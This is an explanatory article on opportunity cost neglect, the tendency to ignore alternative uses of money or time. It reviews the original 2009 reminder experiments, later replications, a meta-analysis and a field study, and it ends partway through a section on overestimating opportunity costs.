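# Opportunity cost neglect: the failure to consider what else a resource could do

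## What is opportunity cost neglect, and how was it shown?

Opportunity cost neglect is the tendency to judge an option without considering what the same money, time or effort could do elsewhere. The opportunity cost of using a resource is the value of the best alternative that the user gives up. Economics textbooks assume that consumers take opportunity costs into account. Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009) challenged that assumption in *Opportunity Cost Neglect* with a series of shopping experiments. They reminded some buyers that unspent money can buy other things, and this changed what people chose, even though every buyer already knows it. Most later experiments on the subject adapt the design of these studies.

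*Evidence for Opportunity Cost Neglect in the Poor* (Plantinga, Krijnen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a movie ticket that costs $8.50. The buyer could instead spend that money on something else or save it. If the best alternative for a particular buyer is lunch, the opportunity cost of the ticket is the value of that lunch. The value of a paperback the buyer could also have chosen isn't added, because $8.50 would have paid for only one of them. Opportunity cost differs from person to person, even when everyone pays the same price. A buyer who wants the most from the money should buy the ticket only if the film is worth more to them than the lunch.

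The focal option is the purchase, programme or project a person is presented with, such as the film at the box office. An outside option is another use of the money that isn't presented, such as lunch. The buyer weighs lunch against the film only if they happen to think of it.

### Considered, underweighted or absent

In a 1974 accounting journal article, Selwyn Becker, Joshua Ronen and George Sorter wrote that "people intuitively take opportunity costs into account." A shopper looking at beluga caviar, they wrote, considers how much hamburger the same money would buy. In their experiment, which Neumann and Friedman described in *Opportunity Costs* (1978), participants had to choose one of two investment projects. Participants could see both projects, so the experiment is a poor guide to purchases such as a cinema ticket, where buyers have to think of the alternatives themselves. In 2004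 Erica Okada and Stephen Hoch still described the opportunity cost of money as easy to assess, because the next best use of a dollar stays much the same from one situation to another.

Richard Thaler proposed in 1980 that people give opportunity costs too little weight compared with out-of-pocket costs. For a university student, fees are an out-of-pocket cost, and the salary they could be earning instead is an opportunity cost. In Thaler's view, the student may well be aware of the lost salary but gives a dollar of it less weight than a dollar of fees.

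Frederick and colleagues went further, proposing that people often don't think of the alternative at all, rather than thinking of it and giving it too little weight. A high price can put buyers off even if they don't think about what else the money could buy, so the fact that people respond to prices doesn't prove that they consider opportunity costs. The price may be higher than they regard as normal, the gap between two prices may seem too large for the difference in quality, or paying may be unpleasant.

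The dispute is over whether shoppers usually think of any particular alternative at all. Nobody expects them to consider every alternative, because the list has no natural end. One of the researchers bought a cognac truffle for $3 and ate it, and then a friend asked whether it had been worth the money. He thought of six Snickers bars, a magazine, a better glass of wine with dinner, a bigger apartment next year if he saved consistently, and the $49-a-month satellite television that he hardly watched. He admitted that he did not know whether the truffle had been worth it.

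Earlier psychology research gave some reason to doubt that people consider opportunity costs. In 1993 Paolo Legrenzi, Vittorio Girotto and Philip Johnson-Laird described an opportunity to participants, such as seeing a film in a foreign city, and let them ask questions before deciding whether to go. Nearly all the questions concerned the film, and hardly any concerned alternatives such as a museum or a sports match. Psychologists call this narrowing of attention "focusing". People asked about alternatives more often when the researchers supplied a context that included them, as Zhang, Ji and Li (2017) recount in *Cultural Differences in Opportunity Cost Consideration*. In *Focusing effects in predecisional information acquisition*, Del Missier and Ferrante (2007) called the original evidence weak but found stronger support for the effect in three experiments of their own.

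Steven Jones and colleagues came closer to the later method in *Choices and Opportunities* (1998), which distinguished an "opportunity" ("Should I move to New York?") from a "choice" ("Should I move to New York or stay in Chicago?"). The two questions are logically the same, since a person in Chicago who does not move stays there. College students saw many of their own decisions as opportunities, and people were more likely to take a reasonably attractive option when it was presented that way. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had found in 1986 that people changed their decisions when the opportunity costs were spelled out for them. The 2009 experiments used a much less explicit prompt, which in most cases named no alternative and gave no information.

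### The reminder method

The idea came from one researcher's experience in a shop. He had spent nearly an hour trying to choose between a $1,000 Pioneer stereo and a $700 Sony when the salesman asked whether he would rather have the Pioneer, or the Sony and $300 worth of CDs. He bought the Sony at once, although the question gave him no information he couldn't have worked out himself.

In Study 1a, Frederick and colleagues asked 150 students at Arizona State University to imagine finding a video on special sale for $14.99. It was their favourite type of film with their favourite actor, and they had been thinking of buying it for a long time. Everyone could choose to buy it. For half of the students, assigned at random, the other option read "Not buy this entertaining video"; for the rest it read "Keep the $14.99 for other purchases". The two options have the same consequences, so if people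 already have other purchases in mind, the reminder in the second wording should make no difference. But 75% of the first group chose to buy, against 55% of the second. The researchers found similar results with a dinner event and a pair of sunglasses.

Researchers in this field usually express such a gap as an odds ratio. The odds of a choice are the share of people who make it divided by the share who do not:

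- without the reminder, 0.75 / 0.25 = 3
- with the reminder, 0.55 / 0.45 = 1.22

Dividing 3 by 1.22 gives an odds ratio of about 2.45, where 1 would mean no difference. The share of people who bought the video was about 1.36 times as high without the reminder (75% versus 55%), not 2.45 times as high. When a choice is common, an odds ratio makes the difference look larger than the percentages do.

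Cohen's d is a standard measure of effect size that can be compared across different kinds of experiment. When the outcome is an average, d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread among individuals. For a yes-or-no choice, a common method is to multiply the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by √3/π, or about 0.55, assuming that a continuous willingness to buy lies behind each answer. An odds ratio of 2.45 has a logarithm of about 0.90, so d is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Maguire, Persson and Tinghög (2023) found an average d of 0.22 across 39 experiments in their meta-analysis, *Opportunity cost neglect*.

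Study 1a had only about 75 students in each group, so its estimate of the effect is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around the fall of 20 percentage points runs from roughly 5 to 35. The new wording also does a little more than remind students of the alternative, because it describes not buying the video as keeping the money and drops the second mention of the video as "entertaining". There are separate disputes about whether a change in choices proves that people had neglected the alternative, and whether they choose better afterwards.

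### Cheaper models, real mugs and a rival explanation

Choosing among several products already means giving something up, which might lead shoppers to think of other sacrifices without a reminder. Study 1b tested that possibility online with 196 people, who could choose a 32-gigabyte iPod touch for $399, a 16-gigabyte one for $299, or neither. For about half, the description of the cheaper model ended with the words "leaving you $100 in cash". Among those who bought an iPod, 37% chose the cheaper model without those words and 73% chose it with them (d ≈ 0.84).

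In each group, 51 people declined both iPods. The reminder therefore moved buyers from one model to the other but did not reduce buying, although $299 also has other uses. One explanation is that people considered only the $100 that the phrase mentioned. The equal numbers also make the comparison among buyers easier to trust than if the reminder had changed how many people bought, but that comparison includes only 46 people in one group and 48 in the other, not the full sample.

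Participants may also have taken the reminder as a hint to be thrifty and acted on it. This would be a demand effect, in which people do what they guess the experimenter wants. Frederick and colleagues ran a similar study in which people also rated how important it is to be frugal, how guilty they would feel about buying the expensive model, and how frivolous that purchase would be. The reminder again shifted choices, but the ratings did not differ between the groups.

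Study 1c used real money, which gives people a reason to follow their own preferences rather than the experimenter's. Eighty-eight Arizona State students each received $10 for taking part in an unrelated study, then chose between an insulated metal travel mug at $10 and a plain ceramic one at $3.99. Half of them read that the ceramic mug would leave them "an extra $6.01 in cash to spend on something else". In that group, 60% chose the ceramic mug, compared with 40% in the other.

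The mug experiment is the only one in which participants paid for what they chose, and its result is borderline. The published p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the reminder had no effect, is .05, but the published chi-square of 3.63 corresponds to about .057, just above the usual threshold. The difference amounts to about nine students. It is in the same direction as in the hypothetical studies, but on its own the experiment is modest evidence that the effect persists when people spend real money.

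Study 2 took on a rival explanation, which comes from Thaler's work on how people value gains and losses. Each extra dollar matters less as the total grows, so a small sum has more impact when it stands alone than when it is part of a larger one. Thaler found that people preferred losing $200 and getting $25 to simply losing $175, although the net loss is the same. If v is the value that a person attaches to a gain or loss, then

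v(25) + v(−200) > v(−175).

Perhaps "leaving you $100" works this way. Naming the price difference separately would give it more weight, even if nobody thought about other purchases.

To separate the two explanations, Frederick and colleagues asked 110 MBA students at MIT to imagine they had just won $1,000 on a lottery ticket and to choose between two stereos. One group saw plain descriptions, another saw the usual reminder, and a third saw the $300 price difference described as an extra charge for the better stereo. The extra charge also draws attention to the price difference, but it ties the $300 to the better stereo and so gives less reason to think of other uses.

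| Group | Listed first | Listed second | Chose the $700 stereo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | $700 stereo | $1,000 stereo | 59% |
| Extra charge | $700 stereo | "Spend $300 more" for the $1,000 stereo | 51% |
| Reminder | $1,000 stereo | $700 stereo, "leaving you $300" | 82% |

Both phrases named the price difference separately, but only the reminder pushed people towards the cheaper stereo, which suggests that naming the difference was not enough. The extra-charge group chose the cheaper stereo slightly less often than the control group, but this difference was not reliable.

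The table also shows a flaw in the stereo study. In the published materials, the cheaper stereo comes first for two groups and second for the reminder group. If people tend to favour the option they read last, some of the jump to 82% has nothing to do with opportunity costs, and with fewer than 40 students in each group, we can't tell how much. The iPod study kept its options in the same order in both versions, but it had no extra-charge group, so it can't test the rival explanation. The case against that explanation therefore rests on one small comparison in which both the wording and the order of the options changed.

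### What buyers had in mind

Since these results only measure choices, Frederick and colleagues used Study 3 to try to observe people's thoughts directly. They also tested whether people would think of opportunity costs without a reminder if they worked harder at the decision. They gave the stereo choice to 235 Yale students, with or without the phrase "leaving you $300 in cash". Some students just chose, while others first listed every advantage and disadvantage they could think of for each stereo.

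Listing pros and cons did not remove the effect. The reminder raised the cheaper stereo's share from 66% to 87% among students who simply chose, and from 70% to 86% among those who made lists. In a separate study, people held a long number in memory while choosing. If neglect came from a lack of mental effort, this should have made the reminder matter more, but it did not. The usual advice to think harder may therefore not help much, because people can think at length about two stereos without considering what else the money could buy.

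The students' lists support the same conclusion. Two raters checked them for any mention of outside goods, such as having money left over for CDs or clothes. In the control group, 13% of students mentioned outside goods, compared with 30% of those who saw the reminder. Both groups listed about four thoughts per person on average, so the reminder changed what students wrote about rather than how much they wrote. Other studies also found few such mentions. Thomas Brown found in 2005 that fewer than 10% of his participants mentioned outside goods when explaining how they decided the most they would pay for something. Scott Rick, Cynthia Cryder and George Loewenstein found only two comments that resembled a weighing of opportunity costs in more than 2,200 accounts of regretted purchases.

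These figures are the best evidence that people fail to consider opportunity costs rather than merely underweight them, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Students asked to list the good and bad points of two stereos may have thought the task was only about stereos and left out a passing thought about rent. Even among the students who had just read a reminder that they would have $300 left, 70 per cent mentioned no outside goods. The printed statistics are also inconsistent, because the test on the number of thoughts implies 73 students, while the test on their content would need about twice as many to produce the reported value.

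Frederick and colleagues then tested whether the thoughts explain the choices. They used a Sobel test to estimate how much of the reminder's effect on the choice of stereo came through the mention of outside goods. The result was z = 1.6, with p = .05 on a one-tailed test, which counts only deviations in the predicted direction. The more usual two-tailed test would give p of about .11. It is plausible that the reminder changed choices by prompting these thoughts, but study 3 does not firmly establish this.

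In study 4, the choice itself contained no reminder of other uses for the money. In a packet of questionnaires, 150 Yale undergraduates chose between two cell phones, the better of which cost $20 more. Some of the students had first filled in a seemingly unrelated survey, with its own title and typeface, which asked them to list several things costing around $20 that they would like to buy. Among these students, 47% chose the cheaper phone, compared with 30% of the others. Both groups saw the same phones described in the same words, so the gap can't be due to the phrasing of an option or the separate naming of a price difference. It is also hard to see the phone question as a hint to be thrifty.

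The list may still have had a broader effect than supplying alternatives to a phone. In another study by the same researchers, the same task led people to predict stronger reactions to finding or losing a $20 bill, and made them less willing to accept a pay cut for a more satisfying job. Perhaps people value money more when they remember what it buys. That is close to the original idea, but not quite the same as weighing a better phone against a particular $20 purchase.

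Which alternative comes to mind also matters. The $300 reminder was much less effective when it came with an unattractive example of how to spend the money, a weekend trip to Des Moines, Iowa. But bundling the cheaper stereo with a $300 video recorder made it more popular than a plain description did, even though a buyer with $300 in cash could have bought the recorder or anything else. People seem to accept the alternative they are given rather than look for a better one. Advertisers can use this to make an opportunity cost look large or small. Frederick and colleagues cite an IKEA advertisement that showed an expensive cabinet with one pair of shoes beside a cheap cabinet with 48 pairs, for about the same total. A De Beers advertisement for diamond earrings carried the line "Redo the kitchen next year", which implied that buying the diamonds would only delay the remodeling. Relief agencies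 that ask for the price of a cup of coffee also choose a small opportunity cost for the donor to consider.

### Tightwads and spendthrifts

If the reminder works by supplying a missing thought, it should have little effect on people who already think this way. Study 5 tested this by comparing "tightwads", who find it painful to spend money and might already think this way, with "spendthrifts", who find it easy. Three hundred people recruited online made the stereo choice, with or without the reminder, and then answered four questions about their spending habits. The reminder raised the cheaper stereo's share from 41% to 87% among spendthrifts and from 65% to 80% among tightwads, though the increase among tightwads could be due to chance.

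Showing that the two groups differ requires a direct test of the difference, which here gave p = .08. A large effect in one group and an uncertain one in the other is not enough. The groups were also small, with only about 65 of the 300 people in each, judging from the chi-square values. Tightwads might also prefer the cheaper stereo because they find spending painful, without thinking of other purchases. Most of them chose it without any reminder, so the reminder could change fewer of their choices. The pattern matches what Frederick and colleagues predicted, but it would not persuade anyone who doubted their other evidence.

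The same reasoning led them to expect less neglect among very poor people and those on fixed incomes, for whom one purchase often visibly rules out another. They expected more neglect of time than of money, because people tend to feel they have time to spare, with a possible exception for lawyers and consultants who bill by the hour. The 2009 experiments tested neither prediction. Their participants were mostly students at American universities considering hypothetical purchases.

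## How large is the effect in later studies?

Plantinga and colleagues tested the prediction about poor people in five online experiments, with far larger samples than the original studies. They recruited 2,438 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them whether they would buy an attractive product. The first four experiments used the same reminder as the 2009 video study. The fifth instead had people make a list before deciding whether to buy a tablet. They listed either what else they could buy with $249.99 or what they would have to go without if they bought the tablet. The two lists had similar effects, so the table combines them. An odds ratio above 1 means that the reminder reduced buying.

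| Product | Price | People | Bought, no reminder | Bought, reminder | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DVD | $14.99 | 320 | 43.8% | 38.0% | 1.27 |
| Tablet | $249.99 | 328 | 62.3% | 53.4% | 1.44 |
| Movie ticket | $8.50 | 642 | 72.0% | 55.2% | 2.09 |
| Concert ticket | $50.00 | 637 | 60.1% | 49.7% | 1.52 |
| Tablet, listing task | $249.99 | 511 | 68.9% | 40.5% | 3.26 |

The reminder reduced buying every time, although chance could explain the reduction in the first two experiments. The DVD experiment closely copied the 2009 video study with twice as many people, and buying fell by 6 percentage points instead of 20. The 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 17. That excludes the original 20, but the original estimate was so imprecise that the two results don't clearly conflict. Far fewer people wanted the DVD in the first place (44%,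 against 75% in 2009), perhaps because streaming had made DVDs less attractive.

Across the five experiments, buying fell from 62.8% to 47.8% on average, and the pooled odds ratio was about 1.85, with an interval from 1.35 to 2.56. The listing task contributes a lot to that figure. Tablet purchases fell by 9 percentage points when people read a phrase about other purchases and by 28 points when they wrote a list. Unlike the phrase, a list gives people specific alternatives to consider, but writing one can also help them guess what the experimenter is interested in. In the 2009 cell phone study, the list was disguised as a separate survey, but here it was not.

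### Rich and poor shoppers

Thaler had also predicted less neglect among poor people, and an experiment by Stephen Spiller gave the idea some support. In a shopping game, Spiller gave players either $20 of store credit every Monday for four weeks or $80 at the start. Players on the weekly allowance looked at upcoming offers more often before they spent anything.

Plantinga and colleagues therefore expected the reminder to have less effect on people with lower incomes. They divided each household's income by the square root of the number of people in it, then tested whether the reminder's effect varied with this adjusted income. No experiment found a statistically reliable change in the predicted direction, and the first tablet experiment found the opposite, a reliably larger effect on poorer participants. Pooled over all five experiments, the effect changed by 0.08 on the log-odds scale per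 $10,000 of income, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.21. A negative number would have supported the prediction. Even at −0.05, a $40,000 difference in income would change the effect by only 0.2, about a third of its average size. Tests using subjective wealth, social status and life below the federal poverty line led to the same conclusion.

Poorer participants said they found it slightly easier to think of other uses for the money, but they listed slightly fewer of them.

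Perhaps the participants were not poor enough. About 15% lived below the US poverty guideline, which is enough to study ordinary poverty but not extreme poverty. Participants also weren't spending their own money, so poor people's budgets may not have affected their answers. Plantinga and colleagues replied that richer participants were more willing to buy, which suggests that people did consider their finances, and that earlier studies with similar online samples had found differences by income. The first reply is weak, because the correlation between income and buying was only 0.07. The results are evidence against a large difference between rich and poor in imagined purchases. They don't contradict Spiller's game, in which the credit really did run out, because being poor is not the same as facing a binding limit at the moment of choice.

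### The pooled estimate

Maguire and colleagues registered their plan for a meta-analysis in advance and began collecting studies in August 2020. They accepted experiments that randomly assigned each person to see only one of two versions of a decision, which were alike except that one made the other uses of a resource more prominent. The report also had to be in English and contain the statistics needed to calculate an effect. Of 1,614 articles, 12 qualified. These contained 39 experiments, seven of them unpublished, with 12,093 participants. Some participants made more than one decision, so there were 14,005 observations.

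The average log odds ratio was 0.39, with an interval from 0.26 to 0.52. This equals an odds ratio of 1.48, or the d of 0.22 given earlier. Results differed quite a bit among experiments, and chance alone would not explain about 63% of that variation. Only one experiment found a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction.

If journals prefer striking findings, or researchers don't publish null results, the average of published effects comes out too high. One way to look for this publication bias is a funnel plot, which shows each experiment's effect against its precision. Large experiments should cluster near the true value, and small ones should scatter widely but evenly on both sides of it. When small experiments with weak or negative effects are missing, one side of the funnel is thin. Maguire and colleagues found this kind of asymmetry with two statistical tests (p = .01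 in each), and the larger experiments in their set had effects closer to zero.

Much of the lopsidedness comes from the 2009 paper. Without its experiments, neither test finds a reliable asymmetry (p = .40 and .29), and the average log odds ratio falls to 0.29, or a d of 0.16. The interval around it runs from 0.177 to 0.40, which gives odds ratios from about 1.19 to 1.49. (The published upper limit of 1.70 doesn't match the log odds and looks like a slip.)

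In the original 2009 video study, 75% of people would buy without a reminder and 55% would buy with one. An odds ratio of 1.34 implies a smaller drop, from 75% to about 69%, because the odds of buying fall from 3 to 2.24. The interval runs from 67% to 72%. A fall of 6 points could still matter to a retailer with a million customers, but it would be too small to notice among a few dozen.

The early samples were small, which helps to explain the gap between 69% and 55%. If the true fall is 6 points, a study with 75 people in each group would find a statistically significant fall only about one time in eight, and only when chance had increased the difference to 14 points or more. Small studies that get noticed therefore tend to exaggerate the effect, even without misconduct. This is a reason to expect the first paper on any effect to report a larger one than later papers do.

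The 0.16 estimate may still include some publication bias, although Maguire and colleagues describe it as controlling for bias. They dropped one paper, which does not correct for results missing from the rest, and with fewer experiments the tests are less likely to detect any bias that remains. The 2009 experiments may also have had stronger effects for reasons other than bias, such as their student participants or more expensive products. All the experiments with prices between $500 and $1,000 came from the 2009 paper, so nobody can separate the effect of a high price from the effect of being in the original set.

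### Donations, time and culture

Of the 39 experiments, 21 concerned consumer goods. Excluding the 2009 studies, their average odds ratio was 1.46, close to the figure for the whole collection. There is much less evidence on other subjects. On health policy, *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy* (Persson and Tinghög, 2020) reports a fall of six to ten percentage points in willingness to fund a programme.

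The donation results come from a single paper. Moche, Erlandsson and colleagues (2020), in *Opportunity Cost in Monetary Donation Decisions to Non-identified and Identified Victims*, asked 1,143 Swedish adults to imagine six requests for small donations, for causes such as clean water and breast cancer. On the first request, 60.9% agreed to give without a reminder that the money had other uses, and 47.2% agreed with one. Over all six requests the gap shrank to about 4 points, mostly because people who saw no reminder became less generous. Seeing one charity after another may have reminded them of other uses for the money, or they may have grown tired of being asked. It made no difference whether the reminder mentioned other charities or the donor's own spending.

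In a second study, 1,254 people imagined being asked at a supermarket checkout to give to an anti-bullying charity. The reminder reduced giving from 61.2% to 57.2%, a drop that could be due to chance. It reduced giving by about 11 points when the appeal had no named victim, but had no reliable effect when the appeal showed a child with a name and a photograph. Moche and colleagues had predicted this pattern, on the theory that people who have a strong emotional response think little about other ways to spend the money, and they reported it in both studies. But their published test compares all four groups at once, so it doesn't isolate the difference in the reminder's effect between the two kinds of appeal. Calculated from the percentages, that difference is reliable in the second study (p of about .02) but not in the first (about .3).

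Frederick and colleagues expected people to neglect the opportunity cost of time more than that of money. The meta-analysis can hardly test this, because it includes only three sets of experiments, all unpublished, in which people read reminders that they could spend their time on something else. The average differences were 19.5, 2.9 and 1.6 percentage points, and the largest came from the smallest sample, 182 students. The meta-analysis also lists Zhang and colleagues' comparison of Canadian and Chinese students under "time", but that comparison was about shopping.

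Earlier research suggested that East Asians pay more attention to an object's context than North Americans do. Unmentioned alternatives are part of the context of a purchase, so Zhang and colleagues expected Chinese students to need the reminder less. Their first study offered 240 students in the two countries an imaginary backpack for $29.99, or the equivalent in yuan. The reminder made both groups less inclined to buy, by about the same amount (d of about 0.3 overall). The Chinese students considered opportunity costs more often than the other group, but this difference appeared only after the researchers adjusted for spending habits and pocket money.

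In the second study, 138 students at a Canadian university chose between two laptops that differed in price by $100. Some first listed things they could buy with $100, as in the 2009 cell phone study, but this time the list had no detectable effect. The sample was too small for this result to be conclusive, since the interval for d, about −0.4 to 0.3, includes the pooled estimate. Chinese students were more likely to choose the cheaper laptop, but they also came from families with lower incomes, and this difference disappeared once the analysis took income into account. Students from poorer families mentioned opportunity costs more often. Plantinga and colleagues looked for this pattern in a much larger sample and did not find it.

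In related studies, people choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. They become more patient when the options explicitly state that taking the early money means receiving $0 later. A replication, *Can asymmetric subjective opportunity cost effect explain impatience in intertemporal choice*, found this kind of effect with the original sums and when the early payment was clearly the more popular choice, but not when the later payment was clearly more popular.

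### Decisions with real consequences

Nearly all of these choices were hypothetical. The only experiment in the meta-analysis with real purchases is the small 2009 mug study. A recent field experiment had both a large sample and real consequences, though it tested something rather different from a shopping reminder. For *Information Framing and Student Decisions* (2026), Behlen, Brade and colleagues sent letters to 2,222 new students at a technical university in Nuremberg in the autumn of 2021. German public universities charge no tuition fees, so most of the cost of an extra semester is the salary the student could have been earning. Only 15% of students there finish within the standard seven semesters.

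One group received a general welcome letter. A second group's letter added the typical starting salary of graduates from the student's own programme. A third group's letter gave the same salary figure and said that each additional semester could cost about half of it. The researchers expected this last letter to make students study faster, but those who received it signed up for, attempted and passed no more course credits than the other groups. The confidence intervals exclude an improvement of more than 0.05 standard deviations, which is well below either estimate from the meta-analysis.

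However, 12.9% of students who read about the cost of a semester had dropped out by the end of the first semester, compared with 10.1% of those who received the general letter (p = .085). The increase was concentrated among students whose background already put them at high risk of dropping out. In that group, 20.5% of those who read about the cost dropped out, compared with 14.6% of those who received the general letter. By the third semester, the overall gap had shrunk to less than 2 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Behlen and colleagues conclude that the letter led some students to leave earlier who would have left anyway. That is plausible, but the first-semester effect is uncertain, and the analysis by risk was exploratory.

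The letter's failure to speed students up is weak evidence about opportunity cost neglect. A shopper who thinks of a better use for $15 can keep the money, but a student who realises what a semester costs still has to pass the exams, in an order that the university largely sets. The letter also did more than remind students of what they knew, since 80% of those surveyed beforehand had underestimated graduate salaries. Still, the experiment shows that policymakers can't assume an effect of 0.2 in a questionnaire will carry over to the behaviour they want to change.

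Behlen and colleagues cite one other field study that tried an opportunity cost message. Kristal and Whillans (2020), in *What we can learn from five naturalistic field experiments that failed to shift commuter behaviour*, tested several ways to get commuters to carpool or otherwise change how they travel. Across the experiments, d ranged from −0.01 to 0.05.

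## Does a change after a reminder prove neglect, and is the new choice better?

When a reminder changes people's choices, what they were thinking beforehand is still unclear. Frederick and colleagues infer that they had neglected opportunity costs, because the reminder tells them nothing new and should not change the mind of anyone who had already compared the purchase with other uses of the money.

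The argument assumes that repeating something a person has already considered has no effect. Some notation helps to show what follows if that is false. Let f be the value of the focal option to a buyer, and o the value of the best outside option the buyer knows of. Leaving aside the discomfort of paying, suppose the person buys when

f > w × o,

where w is the weight that the outside option gets in the decision. The textbook consumer has a w of 1. For someone who never thinks of the alternative, w is 0, and for someone who underweights it, as Thaler proposed, w is somewhere in between. Anything that raises w will stop some purchases. So even if the reminder works only through w, a fall in buying shows just that w went up. It doesn't show that w began at 0, or that it stopped at 1.

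The size of the fall in purchases is also a poor measure of how common neglect is. If the reminder in the 2009 video study made nobody keener to buy, it changed the decision of 20% of the students. The 55% who would buy either way may also have ignored the alternatives, but wanted the video more than anything else they could get for $14.99. For the same reason, a reminder that changes nothing doesn't prove that people had already considered other uses for the money.

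### Hints, suggestions and attention

Participants could read the reminder as advice to be thrifty. Frederick and colleagues replied that the reminder did not change people's ratings of frugality, guilt or frivolity. This evidence is limited because they gave no sample size or averages for the ratings, and because people can act on a hint to spend less without changing their opinion of frugality.

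The listing task in the cell phone study is a better reply, but listing can do more than repeat what a student had already considered. A student who had already weighed the better phone against $20 in savings might not have thought of a particular book until asked to list alternatives. The result shows that thinking of specific alternatives changes choices, but not that the students who made no list had thought of none.

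Some stronger evidence against the thrift reading comes from experiments in which a reminder about money affected some purchases but not others. Read, Olivola and Hardisty (2017), in *The Value of Nothing*, describe this work by Chatterjee and colleagues, who pointed out either the money or the time that people would give up. With material goods such as computers, the reminder about money made the cheaper option more attractive, but the reminder about time did not. With experiences such as holidays, people responded to the reminder about time but not the one about money. If the reminder about money were just a general hint to economise, it should have worked on holidays too.

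A reminder can also change a choice by suggesting an unusually good alternative, which raises o rather than w. Frederick and colleagues accept that this may have happened in the stereo shop, since CDs go with a stereo and the customer might not have thought of anything as attractive himself. Someone who had already compared the better stereo with a month's groceries could sensibly switch to the cheaper one after hearing about the CDs. The objection applies less directly to the phrase "other purchases", which is not a specific suggestion, but buyers who read it may still think of something better than they had in mind.

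Whoever picks the alternative strongly influences the answer. Frederick and colleagues describe an advertisement by the investment firm Sun America that presented a $13,000 diamond ring as $60,296 missing from a loved one's retirement account. That is roughly what $13,000 becomes after 20 years at 8%, so the advertisement compared a current price with a distant future balance. An apparently antiwar website expressed the cost of the Iraq war as nine Twinkies per American per day for a year, which could have made the war look cheap.

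A reminder may also change a choice by shifting attention, and this explanation is the hardest to separate from neglect. Stephanie Smith and Ian Krajbich found in an eye-tracking study that looking at an option people already like makes it more appealing at that moment. Ohio State University's *What are you looking at* gives the example of someone at a vending machine who slightly prefers a peanut butter bar to a plain chocolate one. If they look longer at the plain bar, they become more likely to choose it, even though they knew about both bars from the start.

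Smith, Spiller and Krajbich (2025) applied this idea to reminders in *The role of visual attention in opportunity cost neglect and consideration*. Krajbich Lab (2025), Krajbich's research group at the University of California, Los Angeles, reports that people looked more at an outside option worded as "Keep Money" than at one worded as "Don't Buy", and that their looking had a stronger effect on what they chose. This helps to explain how a reminder works, but it doesn't show the starting value of w. People who had never thought about keeping the money would look at the new words, but so might people who had already thought about it and now gave it more weight.

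### When both options are in view

Read and colleagues tested redundant reminders by asking people to choose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later, such as $100 today or $150 in a year. Each payment is the opportunity cost of the other, so nobody has to think of the alternative. The reminder spelled out what a choice gives up by adding a $0 payment, as in "$100 today and $0 in a year". The researchers added it to one option, to both or to neither.

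In their second study, 262 British residents each made 27 such choices, for example between £25 today and £30 in 80 days. The table shows the four wordings, using the simpler $100 and $150 example, and how often participants chose the later payment under each.

| Sooner option | Later option | Chose the later payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 today | $150 in one year | 42% |
| $100 today | $0 today and $150 in one year | 44% |
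| $100 today and $0 in one year | $150 in one year | 58% |
| $100 today and $0 in one year | $0 today and $150 in one year | 58% |

Adding "$0 in one year" to the sooner payment made people more patient. Adding "$0 today" to the later payment made no reliable difference, whether or not "$0 in one year" was also shown. Read and colleagues' explanation is that people are already well aware that waiting leaves them with nothing today, but give less attention to having nothing in a year if they take the money now. Response times fit this account, since people took substantially longer to choose when they saw "$0 in one year", while "$0 today" had little or no effect on their speed.

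An older explanation was that people prefer sequences that improve over time, and that the zeros turn the later payment into one ($0, then $150) and the sooner payment into a worsening sequence. Read and colleagues tested this with a version of their first study in which both options paid £0 at the halfway point. This creates the same two sequences without pointing to either opportunity cost. People chose the later payment 51% of the time, against 52% with no zeros. The researchers also found the asymmetry with bills, where the patient choice is to pay £10 now rather than £20 in a year, so the zero doesn't simply push people towards whichever option comes later.

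The comparison has an advantage over the shopping experiments, because the two zeros are equally redundant and take up equal space. If repeating a known fact were enough to change a choice, "$0 today" should have made people less patient. People could still be reading the zeros as hints about what to choose. That could explain some of the asymmetry, since most people think of patience as a virtue and may follow a hint towards it more readily than one away from it.

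These results, though, are a problem for the 2009 argument. Participants could see the $150 on the screen, and Read and colleagues say that people know what they are giving up but underweight it, which in the notation above is a w between 0 and 1. A redundant phrase can therefore change a decision even when the alternative is visible, so a change after a reminder can't by itself prove that shoppers had failed to think of other purchases. That claim needs more direct evidence, such as the small share of students who mentioned outside goods when they wrote down their thoughts.

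### When people do consider alternatives

Neglect varies with the situation and the person. In *Opportunity Cost Consideration*, Spiller (2011) found that people considered other uses when they felt constrained, as players on a small weekly allowance did in his shopping game. People with a strong habit of planning did so even without an immediate constraint. His dissertation, *Limited Means and What I Can't Buy* (2011), defines this consideration as thinking of "alternative uses for one's resources" when deciding whether to spend them on a particular option. By that definition, a person can consider opportunity costs and still miss the best alternative.

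Memory affects which alternatives people consider. Spiller found that people are more likely to think of typical uses of a resource than unusual ones, and that the uses of some resources are easier to think of than those of others. A bookshop voucher might make someone think of other books, while $15 in cash has so many possible uses that none stands out. The most typical use may not be the most valuable. Someone may compare a concert with a restaurant meal, because they usually spend money for an evening out on one or the other, and not think of a dental visit, even if it would be worth more to them.

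Spiller also found that people who considered opportunity costs were less likely to buy the focal option than people who did not when the alternatives were appealing, but equally likely when they were unappealing. This is what should happen if people weigh f against o, and it fits the weak effect of the reminder that mentioned a trip to Des Moines. A wish to seem thrifty would reduce buying whatever the alternative was. However, the two groups may have differed in other ways, so the result supports this interpretation without proving it.

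Dieting is a similar case. In an experiment that Chicago Booth Review's *How to Set a Better Budget* describes, people judged how fattening a large order of fries was as part of either a day's calories or a week's. People who weren't dieting thought the fries more fattening when they considered a single day. Dieters gave the same answer either way, because for them the fries always meant giving up other food. But a tight limit can also hide other sacrifices. Shah, one of the researchers, says that people under scarcity deal well with the problem in front of them because they focus on it, but his team's earlier work found that they neglect less urgent future demands.

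### Counting more than one alternative

Weiss and Kivetz (2019) found conditions in which consumers overestimate opportunity costs rather than neglect them. In Wisconsin School of Business' *When Or Is More* (2019), Liad Weiss recalls a fellow student at Columbia who had two morning classes at the same time, at opposite ends of the city. The student set several alarm clocks for fear of missing both. He could have attended only one, so oversleeping would have lost him only one class.

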